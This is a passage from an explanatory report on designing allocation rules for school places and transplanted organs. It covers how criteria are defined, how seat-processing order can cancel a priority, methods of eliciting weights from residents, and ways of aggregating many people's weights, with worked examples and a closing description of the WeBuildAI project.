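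Some measures depend on people being willing to answer questions. Los Angeles ranked homeless people for housing partly by a survey, the VI-SPDAT, which added points for disclosing illness, drug use or exchanging sex for money. Someone who distrusted the interviewer and answered no would look less vulnerable. Black and Latino people tended to score lower than white people. Researchers from the University of Southern California and UCLA worked with advisers who had been homeless to revise the wording of the questions and the way staff asked them. School districts have a similar problem if they measure low income by a form that some parents are afraid to fill in.

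A measure can also cover too many people to be useful. According to *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026), Chile classed 69% of its high-school applicants for 2024–25 as socioeconomically vulnerable, but capped the seats reserved for them at 15% of each programme. Most of these applicants therefore have to compete with one another for the reserved seats.

### Writing a definition that works

Suppose the imaginary district keeps the criterion "lives near the school" because parents worried about the walk. Its one-line definition could be:

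*A child lives near the school if, on 15 January, the shortest walking route from the child's home to the nearest pupil entrance is 0.70 miles or less.*

A clerk and a programmer could still read this differently, so the district attaches answers to the questions that they are likely to ask:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which home? | Where the child sleeps on most school nights. If two homes share the week equally, the one the parents name on the form |
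| What if the family moves? | Moves after 15 January do not count, unless the child becomes homeless or enters foster care |
| Which route? | The shortest on the district's walking map of 1 December, using public paths and marked crossings |
| From where to where? | From the street door of the building to the nearest entrance open to pupils |
| How exact? | To the nearest hundredth of a mile, so 0.70 counts and 0.71 does not |
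| What if the map lacks the address? | A clerk measures the route by hand on the same map within five working days |
| What evidence? | A lease, a utility bill or a letter from a shelter |

To test the definition, the district can have the clerk and the programmer separately apply it to the same 20 hard-to-classify addresses. Any disagreement points to a gap in the wording, and it is much better to find that gap before an appeal than during one.

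Whether a district measures distance in a straight line or along a walking route can decide who gets a seat. In the earlier example with two seats and four applicants, B lived 0.4 miles from the school and D lived 0.6 miles away, and the rule "sibling first, then distance" gave the last seat to B. If those were straight-line distances and a railway ran behind B's home, B's walk might be 0.9 miles and D's 0.7, and measuring by walking route would give the last seat to D. A walking route is never shorter than a straight line, so a district that switches to routes but keeps the old cut-off will give priority to fewer children.

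A more precise measure is not necessarily fairer. New Orleans had used seven large zones, and for 2019–20 it introduced a priority for children living within half a mile of certain schools. Valant and Walker cite research showing that white applicants were more likely than Black applicants to live within half a mile of a popular school, and richer applicants more likely than poorer ones. The half-mile rule measured nearness more precisely than the zones did, but who lived near those schools still depended on the housing market.

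### How the order of seats can cancel a criterion

A district can agree on a criterion and define it well, but the software may still fail to put it into effect, as happened in Boston. In 1999 the school committee gave children living in a school's walk zone priority for half of its seats and left the other half open to everyone, as a compromise between supporters of neighbourhood schools and supporters of choice. Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013), in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston*, reran the assignments for 2009 to 2012 and found that the priority had almost no effect. Without it, only 3% of applicants to K1, the main entry grade, would have had a different result.

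The cause was the order in which the software filled the seats. For example, a school might have 100 seats, 100 applicants from the walk zone and 100 from elsewhere, where each applicant has one lottery number.

- **Walk-zone seats first.** The 50 walk-zone children with the best numbers take the 50 walk-zone seats. The other 50 have poor numbers, and they now compete for the open seats with 100 outsiders whose numbers are mixed. Nearly all the open seats go to outsiders. The walk zone ends up with about 50 seats, the same as in a plain lottery.
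- **Open seats first.** The best 50 numbers overall take the open seats, and about 25 of them belong to walk-zone children. The remaining walk-zone children then fill the 50 seats kept for them. The walk zone ends up with about 75 seats.

Boston's software used an order very close to the one that fills walk-zone seats first. Among K1 applicants, the share who got a school in their own walk zone varied like this:

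| Rule | Share placed in their walk zone |
|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 46.2% |
| Boston's actual system, priority at half the seats | 47.2% |
| Half the walk-zone seats, then open seats, then the rest | 50.7% |
| Priority at half the seats, open seats first | 54.8% |
| Priority at all seats | 57.4% |

Changing the order alone has almost three quarters of the effect of going from no priority to full priority. It hardly changes how many children get their first choice, so it mainly affects which children get which schools.

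For 13 years, supporters defended the walk-zone priority and opponents resented it, though it had hardly any effect. Some advocates of neighbourhood schools had suspected that too few children were getting places near home, but could not say why. After the researchers presented their results to the mayor's advisory committee, the district proposed the mixed order in the third row. A regional planning council objected that any extra advantage for the walk zone would hurt Black and Hispanic children, who relied more on schools further away. The superintendent then recommended removing the priority altogether, arguing that it misled people about its effect, and the district voted to do so in March 2013.

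Residents are unlikely to catch a problem like this by reading the rules. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez offered 1,013 people choices between pairs of reserve systems and paid them according to how well they chose for their own group. Many people misunderstood the systems, which could lead them to support the one that served them worse. A panel should therefore not have to vote on processing orders. It can instead decide whether the reserve should be a minimum, which eligible children admitted through the open seats count towards, or an addition to the seats those children would have won anyway. Filling the reserved seats first gives a minimum, and filling the open seats first gives an addition. The panel's answer then goes into the definition of the reserve.

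The order is harder to see when there are two reserves. Some Chilean schools have had one reserve for disadvantaged students and another for academic excellence, each with its own ranking. The law sets eligibility and the rankings, but doesn't specify which reserve a student who qualifies for both should use. Doğan, Imamura and Yenmez (2026), in *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority*, rebuilt the admissions system from public data for the nine cycles from 2017 to 2025 and reproduced all 3,795,168 published results.

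In 127 cases, a programme had both reserves in a given year. Under the order in use, which sends most new applicants to the academic reserve first, eligible students held fewer reserved places than they could have in 25 of those cases, a shortfall of 285 places. Of those places, 264 were in programmes where no rejected student could have got in to raise the count, so most of the shortfall was a matter of labelling. Reversing the order raised the shortfall to 962 places across 104 cases, and up to 591 of those places could have affected who was admitted.

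Doğan and colleagues then designed a procedure that avoids the shortfall in either order, but the order still mattered. Swapping it moved 1,185 applicants to a different programme, equal to about 2% of the applicants who had listed a programme with both reserves. All but six of those who moved also changed schools. Among the affected applicants who were disadvantaged but not eligible for the academic reserve, 247 out of 304 did better when the academic reserve came first, because students who qualify for both reserves then tend to take academic places and leave more of the disadvantaged places for other disadvantaged students. A parents' group that demanded "disadvantaged students first" could well be asking for fewer places for the students it represents.

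From 2023 on, only three programmes at one Chilean school still had both reserves, so few families in Chile face the problem today. A district that plans one reserve for low-income children and another for children living nearby would create the same overlap, and its definition needs to include a rule for children who qualify for both.

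## Asking residents how much each criterion should count

Suppose the imaginary district has now defined three criteria: need (a low household income), a sibling at the school, and distance. If it ranks children by priorities, its panel only has to put the three in order. A composite score needs a weight for each one, and few parents could name those numbers. Elicitation means asking people questions from which an analyst can work out their weights. Wolny (2025) notes that methods of setting weights differ in how complex they are, how easily people can interpret them and how well they withstand error. Different methods can also produce different weights for the same parent.

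### Ranking and dividing 100 points

Ranking is the easiest method. Parents put the criteria in order of importance, and an analyst uses a formula to turn the order into weights. One formula gives three points to the top criterion, two to the next and one to the last, then divides by the total of six. A parent who ranks need first, sibling second and distance third gets weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Another formula averages all the sets of weights that fit the order, which gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The ranking can't show which weights are closer to the parent's view, because a parent who thinks need matters slightly more than a sibling and one who thinks it matters ten times more would give the same ranking.

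Dividing 100 points among the criteria shows how strongly residents care about each one, and it takes only a minute or two. The analyst divides each number by 100 to get the weights. But people favour round numbers, and many spread their points evenly to be fair. The list of criteria also affects the answer. If the organiser splits "distance" into "length of the walk" and "length of the bus ride", the two together will tend to collect more points than distance did alone. Parents can also fill in the form without thinking about what they would give up.

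### Comparing criteria two at a time

In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, people compare the criteria in pairs. pymcdm's *Subjective weights*, the documentation for a software library, gives the usual scale, in which 1 means equal importance, 3 moderate, 5 strong, 7 very strong and 9 extreme. If the less important criterion comes first, the analyst enters a fraction such as 1/3.

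Suppose a parent scores need over sibling at 3, need over distance at 5, and sibling over distance at 2. The analyst fills in this table, where each row compares one criterion with the others:

| | Need | Sibling | Distance | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 1 | 3 | 5 | ∛15 = 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Sibling | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | ∛(2/3) = 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Distance | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | ∛(1/10) = 0.46 | 0.12 |

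The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. The three means add up to 3.80, and each weight is a mean divided by that total. Saaty's calculation uses matrix algebra, but with three criteria it gives the same result.

In a 100-point score, a low income would then earn 65 points, a sibling 23, and living at the school gate 12. In the earlier example, with two seats and a distance rating that falls to 0 at 3 miles, C (low income) would score 69, A (sibling) 23, B 10.4 and D 9.6, so C and A would get the seats.

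The parent's answers don't quite fit together. If need counts three times as much as a sibling, and a sibling twice as much as distance, then need should count six times as much as distance, and the parent said five. Saaty's consistency check measures the size of such mismatches:

1. Multiply the entries in the need row by the three weights and add them up: (1 × 0.6483) + (3 × 0.2297) + (5 × 0.1220) = 1.947.
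2. Divide by need's own weight, which gives about 3.004. The other two rows give the same figure. Perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3, the number of criteria.
3. Take the excess, 0.004, and divide it by the number of criteria minus one. The result, 0.002, is the consistency index.
4. Divide that by 0.58, the average index for tables of this size that a computer has filled in at random. The result is about 0.003.

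The index is (λ − n) / (n − 1), where n is the number of criteria and λ is the figure from step 2, averaged over the rows if they differ. Saaty's rule of thumb is that a final ratio below 0.10 is acceptable, and this parent's ratio is well below that.

Many other answers would pass too. With the other two answers unchanged, the parent could have scored need over distance anywhere from 3 to 9 and still passed. A score of 2 would just have failed, at 0.12. The check can help an analyst find typing errors and circular answers, such as preferring need to siblings, siblings to distance, and distance strongly to need, which gives a ratio of about 1.2. It can't detect that someone misunderstood "need" in the same way throughout. A failed check is a good reason to go back to the parent, but not to delete the answers, since people who were hurried or reading in a second language may well fail more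 often.

The scale also converts a parent's words into numbers that may not match what the parent meant. Somebody who calls need "moderately" more important than a sibling may not mean three times as important. If this parent meant 2, 3 and 1.5 instead of 3, 5 and 2, the weights would be 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. C and A would still get the seats, but the result could change in a closer contest.

The number of comparisons also rises quickly as criteria are added. With n criteria there are n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so three criteria need three comparisons, six need 15 and ten need 45.

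### Why a weight needs a range

A parent can't interpret the weight on distance without knowing how far away the furthest child lives. Larkin and White (2022), in *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, a consultation paper for American transplant policy, explain that the weight on an attribute sets the most points a patient can earn for it. If distance has a weight of 12, the best distance on the scale therefore earns 12 points more than the worst, and the value of one mile depends on how many miles the scale covers.

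Suppose distance has a weight of 12 points, all the applicants live within 2 miles of the school, and the distance rating falls from 1 at the gate to 0 at 2 miles. Each mile lowers a child's score by 6 points. The district then merges with a rural neighbour and stretches the scale so that the rating reaches 0 at 20 miles. The weight is still 12, but each mile now lowers the score by 0.6 points.

Suppose two children, neither from a low-income family, apply to the same school. One has a sibling there and lives 12 miles away, and the other has no sibling there and lives 1 mile away. On the stretched scale, the child with a sibling wins by 27.8 points to 11.4. At the old rate of 6 points a mile, the nearby child would have won, because living 11 miles closer would have been worth 66 points, compared with 23 for having a sibling at the school.

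To keep the old rate, the district would have to give distance 120 points against 65 for need and 23 for a sibling. Scaled back to a total of 100, that comes to 58 for distance, 31 for need and 11 for a sibling. Distance has gone from the least important criterion to the most important, although nobody has changed their mind about a mile. (The sum does assume that the fifteenth mile matters as much as the first. Parents may disagree, in which case the rating should follow a curve.)

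People do not reliably make this correction by themselves. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports experiments in which subjects adjusted their weights to the range less than the theory requires. In the two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the range made no difference to people's answers when they rated importance directly. A district that asks "how important is distance?" will probably get much the same number whether it covers a compact town or a county.

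The scale for each criterion therefore has to be set before residents are asked how much that criterion should count. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, distinguishes a global scale, whose limits are set in advance, from a local one, whose limits come from the options being compared. A school that resets its distance scale each year to the furthest applicant is using a local scale, so one family applying from 20 miles away could make a one-mile difference between other applicants count for almost nothing. A fixed limit, such as 0 points from 3 miles onwards, prevents that.

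### Swing weighting

Swing weighting builds the range into the question. A British government supplement to the Treasury's appraisal manual, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), sets out the method for officials comparing policy options. Adapted to school places, it goes like this:

1. The organiser describes the worst and best position on each criterion, such as living 2 miles away and living at the gate.
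2. Participants decide which move from worst to best should add most to a child's claim. That swing gets 100.
3. They rate every other swing against it. A swing that matters half as much gets 50.
4. The analyst divides each number by the total.

If the distance scale covers 2 miles, a panel might give 100 to need, 40 to a sibling and 20 to distance, for weights of 0.63, 0.25 and 0.13. If it covers 20 miles, the same panel might give 100 to distance, 55 to need and 20 to a sibling, for weights of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.11. The guide says that officials must not derive weights from importance alone. Its own example is a family choosing a car. Safety matters a great deal, but it should have little weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe.

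According to the guide, the method needs an experienced facilitator and at least half a day for anything but the simplest exercise. Most people also find a question about swings strange the first time they hear it. Because the facilitator looks for consensus, a confident parent who speaks first can pull everyone else's numbers towards theirs. Collecting written answers before the discussion would reduce that influence.

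The guide recommends testing whether small changes in the weights alter the result. In its example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5, but moving ten points of weight onto C's strongest criterion puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The guide also mistakenly lists C's rating on the first criterion as 40 in one table and 80 in the next. With the original 40, C would have lost under both sets of weights, so a district should check the ratings as carefully as the weights.

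### Choosing between described cases

In a discrete choice experiment, residents choose between specific cases without having to think about weights. The organiser describes two children and asks which of them should get the last seat at a school. For example, child A comes from a low-income family and lives 2 miles away, and child B has a sibling at the school and lives half a mile away. Each person answers perhaps ten such questions with different details, and a statistician estimates from the choices how much weight people give each criterion.

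The usual model gives each child a score, V, made up of a coefficient for each feature. The probability that a person picks A over B is then

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Software finds the coefficients that make people's actual choices most likely. Suppose they are 1.0 for low income, 0.6 for a sibling and −0.4 for each mile. Child A scores 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and child B scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the model predicts that about 45% of people would choose A.

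Dividing one coefficient by another gives an exchange rate. Here a sibling is worth 1.5 miles and a low income 2.5 miles, which parents can understand and argue about. Unlike exchange rates, percentage weights depend on the range of distances. If distances vary by 2 miles, distance accounts for up to 0.8 of a possible 2.4 points, or 33%. If they vary by 20 miles, it accounts for up to 8 of 9.6 points, or 83%.

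Each question is easy, and people can answer it aloud, but the experiment as a whole is harder to run. Ten answers from one person give little information, so the statistician has to pool many people's answers. The cases also need careful design so that the effects of different features can be separated. When descriptions are long, participants often save effort by looking at a single feature. Still, there is some reason to trust weights that come from judgements about whole cases. In the experiments on ranges, people's failure to adjust for the range was smaller when researchers inferred the weights by regression than when subjects stated the ratios directly.

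### What the old lung rules implied

A statistician can also apply the model to rankings that a computer has already produced, to find the weights that the rules imply. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, did this for the rules that governed American lung transplants before the move to a composite score. Those rules ranked everyone within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital ahead of everyone between 250 and 500, however ill the more distant patients were. The researchers fitted the model to 6,466 rankings for adult donors from 2018, averaging 402 patients each.

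For each attribute they calculated how far it could move a patient's score, from the worst value in the data to the best. The percentages follow from dividing by the total:

| Attribute | Largest possible change in score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, from 0 to 4,415 nautical miles | 30.907 | 81% |
| Medical priority | 3.849 | 10% |
| Blood type | 2.016 | 5% |
| Age group | 1.601 | 4% |

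The much-repeated finding that distance carried 81% of the score depends on a range extending to 4,415 nautical miles, which is further than surgeons would normally send a lung. Farr (2022), a board member of the transplant network, gave the 81% without the range in a talk, *The Continuous Distribution Model*. With the same coefficients and a limit of 1,000 miles, distance's share falls to 48%. At 500 miles it is 32%, slightly less than the share for medical priority.

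The exchange rate between distance and medical priority is a better summary. On average, being 143 nautical miles closer was worth as much as 25 extra points on the old 100-point medical scale. In practice, distance made no difference within a circle, but being outside it could outweigh a large gap in medical scores. A patient scoring 90 who was 251 miles away ranked behind one scoring 50 who was 200 miles away. The fitted scores would have put the sicker patient first, although they matched the real rankings closely overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.93.

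In 2020 the transplant network asked people what the weights should be. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports the answers of 196 participants, of whom 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a category that included recipients' relatives. Participants compared six attributes in pairs, taking eight minutes on average, or about half a minute per question. When each group of participants counted equally, priority for under-18s received the most weight, 22%, and "placement efficiency", which largely means closeness to the donor, received the least, 10%.

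The community may have wanted a smaller cut in the weight of distance than the drop from 81% to 10% suggests. Alcorn warns in a footnote that the 81% depends on an extreme distance, while the goal participants weighed at 10%, improving placement efficiency, had no mileage attached. If they were imagining a 500-mile journey, the fair comparison is with 32%. A fall from 32% to 10% would be much smaller but still large, and it fits the wide criticism of the old circles.

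The weight on survival had a similar problem. Participants considered patients who were likely to live for at least one year after a transplant, and several objected that one year was too short. One wrote, "My vote would be different for longer-term outcomes." OPTN's current score instead rates expected survival over five years.

### The American kidney exercise

The kidney exercise, which ran from 27 January to 23 March 2022, was larger and better documented. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports the results. Participants compared eight attributes in pairs, 28 in all, on the scale from 1 to 9. The organisers described each attribute as a patient, such as "a very nearby candidate" or one who had waited 10 to 15 years.

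The 431 participants were mostly professionals. About 65% worked in transplant hospitals, 10% were patients, and 1%, or about four people, belonged to the general public or an "other" category. Medical urgency, meaning a patient could no longer have dialysis, ranked first, and placement efficiency ranked last. Larkin cautions that this was not a public opinion survey. One version of the results weights the six groups equally, so those four or so people count as much as about 280 hospital professionals.

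On 31 January, four days after the exercise opened, the organisers reworded one option. They told participants to assume that the patient competing with the "very nearby" one was very far away, so that the kidney would need a very long flight. The correction was sensible because it supplied the missing range of distances. But people who had already responded had answered a different question, and the published results combine both groups' answers. A trial run with a dozen people would probably have exposed the problem beforehand.

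The range for waiting time was even looser. Participants weighted it before anyone knew how many points a year of waiting would earn, because the kidney committee settled its recommended scale on 1 April, nine days after the exercise closed. Most members favoured modelling a scale with no ceiling, on which a few patients could earn more than the full weight.

The committee reviewed the weights at the same meeting. According to OPTN (2022), patients and the general public put more weight on whether someone had donated an organ, and less on medical urgency, than other groups did. The vice chair wondered whether they had misunderstood "medical urgency". Another member suggested instead that patients were worried about their own living donors, who might one day need a kidney. Both explanations are plausible, and the weights alone don't show which is right. Members then tried a short pairwise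 exercise on blood types. They found it difficult and were unsure what kind of donor to imagine, so confusion was not limited to lay people.

The written comments show where the method itself struggled:

- **Criteria that depend on each other.** Many participants wrote that nearness should count more for lower-quality kidneys, which tolerate delay less well. The British guide warns that the answer "it depends on" another criterion is a sign that the two are not independent. A single weight on nearness can't express that view.
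- **Criteria that overlap.** Some pointed out that a child would usually live a long time after a transplant anyway, so comparing "a child" with "a patient who will live long" made little sense.
- **Absolute views.** One participant wrote, "Prior Living Donor wins every time." That is a priority, and even a 9 turns it into something that other criteria can outweigh.
- **Unreal pairs.** The method makes people compare every attribute with every other. In the companion exercise for pancreases, with 390 participants, White (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Pancreata Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, prints a complaint that patients who need a pancreas are diabetic and so are unlikely ever to have donated a kidney.

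*Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (Messick, 2024) reports 702 responses on how much each of seven attributes should count in allocating donor hearts. All five groups of respondents ranked the attributes in the same order, from medical urgency at 37.4% overall to closeness to the donor at about 3%. Closeness had also come last for lungs, kidneys and pancreases. The heart committee had expected it to rank higher and asked the public to explain their reasoning.

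Nearness probably ranked low partly because of how the choices were described. When a participant chooses between a very sick patient and a nearby one, the sick patient's problem is vivid, but the description doesn't mention that distance causes delay and sometimes wastes an organ. But the kidney organisers described the long flight for most of the exercise, and nearness still came last, so the low ranking seems to be partly a real preference. OPTN (2023) describes a different approach that the kidney and pancreas committees tried later, in which they chose the outcomes they wanted and used a tool from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to search for weights that would produce them.

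### Choosing a method

| Who is answering | What the district wants to know | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of parents, on paper or online | Which of a long list of criteria deserve attention | Ranking |
| Parents at a public meeting | Roughly how strongly people feel, as a start for discussion | 100 points, with the range printed beside each criterion |
| A committee or panel with three to six criteria and an hour to spare | Where members disagree, pair by pair | Pairwise comparison, with the consistency check used to prompt second thoughts |
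| A panel that can meet for half a day or more | The weights for the draft rule | Swing weighting |
| Hundreds of parents who have no time to learn how the score works | How many miles a sibling or a low income is worth | Choices between described children |
| Anyone who says "always" or "never" | Whether a criterion should outrank all the others | A direct question about a priority |

The district could combine two of these methods. It could ask several hundred families, including many who would never join a panel, to choose between described children, and estimate exchange rates between the criteria from their answers. After seeing these rates, the panel could use swing weighting to set the weights and explain any large departure from the families' rates.

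Whatever the method, the district should first fix the scale for each criterion and print it next to the question. It should test the wording on a few parents by asking them to say aloud what they think each option means. It should also record when each person answered and which wording they saw, because people's answers can change over time even when the questions don't. If the wording has to change partway through, the district can report the two sets of answers separately or ask the early respondents again.

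## Combining different people's judgements into one rule

Elicitation produces many sets of weights for the imaginary district, but its software can use only one. Aggregation, the step that merges them, determines how much influence each person has. The common methods differ most in how they treat people who are outnumbered and people who exaggerate.

| Method | What happens to a minority | What exaggerating achieves |
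|---|---|---|
| Average the weights | Keeps some influence, but often less than its share | Pulls the result towards the exaggerator |
| Take the median of each weight | Can lose all influence to a narrow majority | Usually nothing |
| Give each group an equal say | A small group counts as much as a large one | Most for members of a small group |
| Let people, or models of them, vote on each case | Depends on the voting rule | Possible, but hard to plan |
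| Discuss until the panel agrees | Can persuade the others or give in to them | Little, if the speaker has to defend the number |

### Correcting for who replied

Before combining the replies, the district should check whether they represent the families it serves. Suppose low-income families make up 50% of the district's families but send 30% of the replies. If 60% of the low-income families who reply put need first, compared with 20% of the other families who reply, then (0.30 × 0.60) + (0.70 × 0.20) = 32% of all the families who reply put need first.

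The usual correction multiplies each reply by a number that restores its group to the right size:

Multiplier = group's share of all families / group's share of replies

A low-income family's reply counts 0.50 / 0.30 = 1.67 times, and any other reply counts 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71 times. This gives the same answer as using the true group sizes directly:

Corrected share = (P₁ × s₁) + (P₂ × s₂) + …

Each P is a group's share of all families, and each s is the share of that group's replies that put need first. Here the result is (0.50 × 0.60) + (0.50 × 0.20) = 40%, up from 32%. To correct an average weight, the district replaces each s with that group's average weight.

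The formula assumes that, within each group, families who replied think like those who did not. Suppose only one low-income family in ten replied, and 40% of the rest would have put need first. The true figure is then 42% for the group and 31% for the district, so the raw 32% was more accurate than the corrected figure.

The correction also can't supply the views of a group that sent no replies, fix a confusing question, or adjust for a difference that nobody recorded, such as which parents work nights. It reduces precision too. With these multipliers, 100 replies give the district about as much certainty as 84 replies from a balanced sample. The loss would be much greater if a group had three replies and a large multiplier, because one unusual parent could move the result for the whole district.

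### Average or median

Three parents on the panel, Rosa, Tom and Amir, each divide 100 points:

| | Need | Sibling | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 80 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Tom | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Amir | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 100 |
| Median | 50 | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| Adjusted median | 46.7 | 30 | 23.3 | 100 |

Averages are easy to explain and always add up to 100, but people can manipulate them. If Rosa claims 100 for need and 0 for the rest, the averages become 56.7, 23.3 and 20, which are closer to what she really wants on all three criteria. The medians don't change, because she was already at one end of each list.

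The medians add up to only 90. The district could scale them up to 100, which gives 55.6, 33.3 and 11.1, but scaling would again let people gain by misstating their preferences. Tom would now do better by claiming 45 for need and 45 for a sibling, because a lower median for need raises the share for a sibling.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, solved this problem for residents dividing a budget, and the same method works for weights. For each criterion, the analyst adds artificial answers to the parents' real ones. The artificial answers number one more than the parents and are evenly spaced from 0 to some top value. The analyst then takes the median of all the answers, and raises the top value until the medians for all the criteria total 100. With these three parents' answers, the top value comes to 70, so the artificial answers are 0,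 23.3, 46.7 and 70. For need, the seven answers in order are 0, 20, 23.3, 46.7, 50, 70 and 80, so the median is 46.7.

Rosa's exaggeration doesn't change this result. Freeman and colleagues prove that nobody can bring the outcome closer to their own division by lying, if closeness is measured by adding up the gaps on all the criteria. A parent who cares only about one child's seat might still find a lie that helps, because the proof doesn't cover that goal.

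The adjusted median also protects minorities better. If 100 parents give everything to need and 99 give everything to distance, the plain median gives need all 100 points, while the adjusted version gives about 50 to each. But *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have proved no rule can simultaneously remove the gain from lying, split the points in proportion when each person backs only one criterion, and always avoid results that could be changed to suit somebody better and nobody worse. Cembrano and colleagues designed a proportional rule that keeps the loss from this trade-off small. With three criteria, it always achieves at least 73% of the greatest possible overlap between the result and what people asked for.

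Averaging exchange rates takes more care than averaging points, because the result depends on which way the rates are expressed. Suppose three parents think a sibling is worth 1, 2 and 6 miles. The average is 3 miles. If the rates are expressed the other way, a mile is worth 1, 1/2 and 1/6 of a sibling, which averages 0.56, so a sibling is worth 1.8 miles. The median is 2 miles either way. Dietrich and List (2026) argue more generally in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that an average is meaningful only if the scale isn't arbitrary.

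They also show that averages and medians can both give inconsistent results when the questions are linked. If parents say what a sibling is worth in miles, what a low income is worth in miles, and what a low income is worth in siblings, the three combined answers may contradict each other. The district should combine parents' answers to two of the questions and calculate the third from those results.

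Dietrich and List favour the median overall, partly because a majority thinks it is not too high and a majority thinks it is not too low. They recall Francis Galton's finding, published in 1907, that the median of about 800 guesses at the weight of an ox was 1,207 pounds, when the true weight was 1,198. This supports using the median to estimate something that has a true value. The weight a school district should give to siblings has no true value, so the case for the median there rests on fairness and resistance to manipulation.

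### What averaging does to a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines a proposal to average the preferences of people who judged imaginary accidents involving self-driving cars. Its model has two groups and applies equally well to allocating school places.

Suppose 70% of families count only need and 30% count only distance, so the average weights are 0.7 for need and 0.3 for distance. Each set of weights can be drawn as an arrow on a graph with need on one axis and distance on the other, and the angle between two arrows measures how much two people disagree. The two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart, and the average is 23 degrees from the majority's. If applicants are spread evenly in every direction on the graph, the average weights match the minority's judgement in 23/90, or about 26%, of the comparisons on which the groups disagree.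 This is slightly less than the minority's 30% share of families.

The shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. For instance, some parents may want distance to count against a child so that children from different neighbourhoods mix. When the groups are 150 degrees apart, the same 30% would win only about 13% of disputes.

Feffer and colleagues then let both groups misreport their weights. Sometimes no stable outcome exists, and whenever one does, the majority wins every dispute, because it can always report weights that cancel out the minority's. A form that accepts only points from 0 to 100 limits this tactic, since a parent who has already given need all 100 points can't exaggerate further. Feffer and colleagues also discuss using the weights of one person drawn at random, which removes any reason to lie, but a district would have trouble defending that to everyone else.

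*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging the angles instead. In the 70–30 example, the resulting rule lies 27 degrees from the majority's, the weights become 0.66 and 0.34, and the minority wins exactly 30% of disputes. The paper proves that, with any number of criteria and evenly spread applicants, every group will agree with the rule on at least its own share of all comparisons. This guarantee is rather weak, because two families with unrelated priorities agree on about half of all comparisons by chance. The 30% group would therefore agree with the rule on more than 30% of comparisons here even if the district ignored that group completely.

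Giving each group an equal say protects small groups more strongly, but it can go too far. In the kidney exercise, it gave a handful of people as much influence as hundreds of professionals. The choice of groups also determines how influence is divided. A district that treats "parents", "teachers" and "local businesses" as three equal groups has decided, before collecting any answers, that parents get a third of the influence.

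### A result that nobody chose

Averaging participants' judgements can also select an applicant whom none of them would have selected. Suppose three children apply for one school seat. X has the greatest need but lives far away, Y lives next to the school but has no special need, and Z scores 0.6 on both criteria.

| Weights on need and distance | X | Y | Z | Seat goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent: 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | X |
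| Second parent: 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Y |
| Average: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Z |

A child's score under the average weights is the average of the two parents' scores, and Z's is the highest. Choosing Z is a reasonable compromise if the scores measure how strong each parent thinks a claim is. Each parent would rate a coin toss between X and Y at 0.5 on average, so both should prefer Z at 0.6.

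Averaging the parents' weights is an error if the weights only approximate what the parents believe. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Half of them used thresholds or counted a feature in some other nonlinear way. If both parents think a priority seat should go only to a child with some kind of overwhelming claim, then the average is a view that neither of them holds, because Z has no such claim. Averaging is also an error when the parents disagree about facts or law. If one parent thinks a statute requires the district to put need first and the other thinks it requires putting distance first, one of them may be right, but a half-and-half rule satisfies neither reading.

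The district can't tell from the numbers which of these has happened, but it can easily find out by describing Z to the two parents and asking whether they could accept that result.

### WeBuildAI

A district could also keep everyone's weights separate and let each person vote on every case. That would take too much of their time, so researchers have built models to vote on people's behalf. The first worked system of this kind to allocate a real resource was WeBuildAI, which Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) developed with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose a recipient for each load, sometimes for more than 100 loads a day, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

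The work took a year. Participants came from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Of the 23 who started, 15 finished every session, for $10 an hour. All but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, who also knew little about how deliveries worked, so pantry staff spoke for them. A school district would be doing something similar if it asked head teachers what parents want.

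Building the individual models took several steps:

1. The researchers chose eight factors from earlier interviews: travel time, the recipient organisation's size, local food access, income, poverty, weeks since the last donation, number of recent donations, and type of food.
2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of recipients, and software estimated a weight for each factor from the choices.
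3. Participants then wrote their own scoring rules by giving points to each factor, and tried the rules on a few pairs.
4. Many answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the first model.
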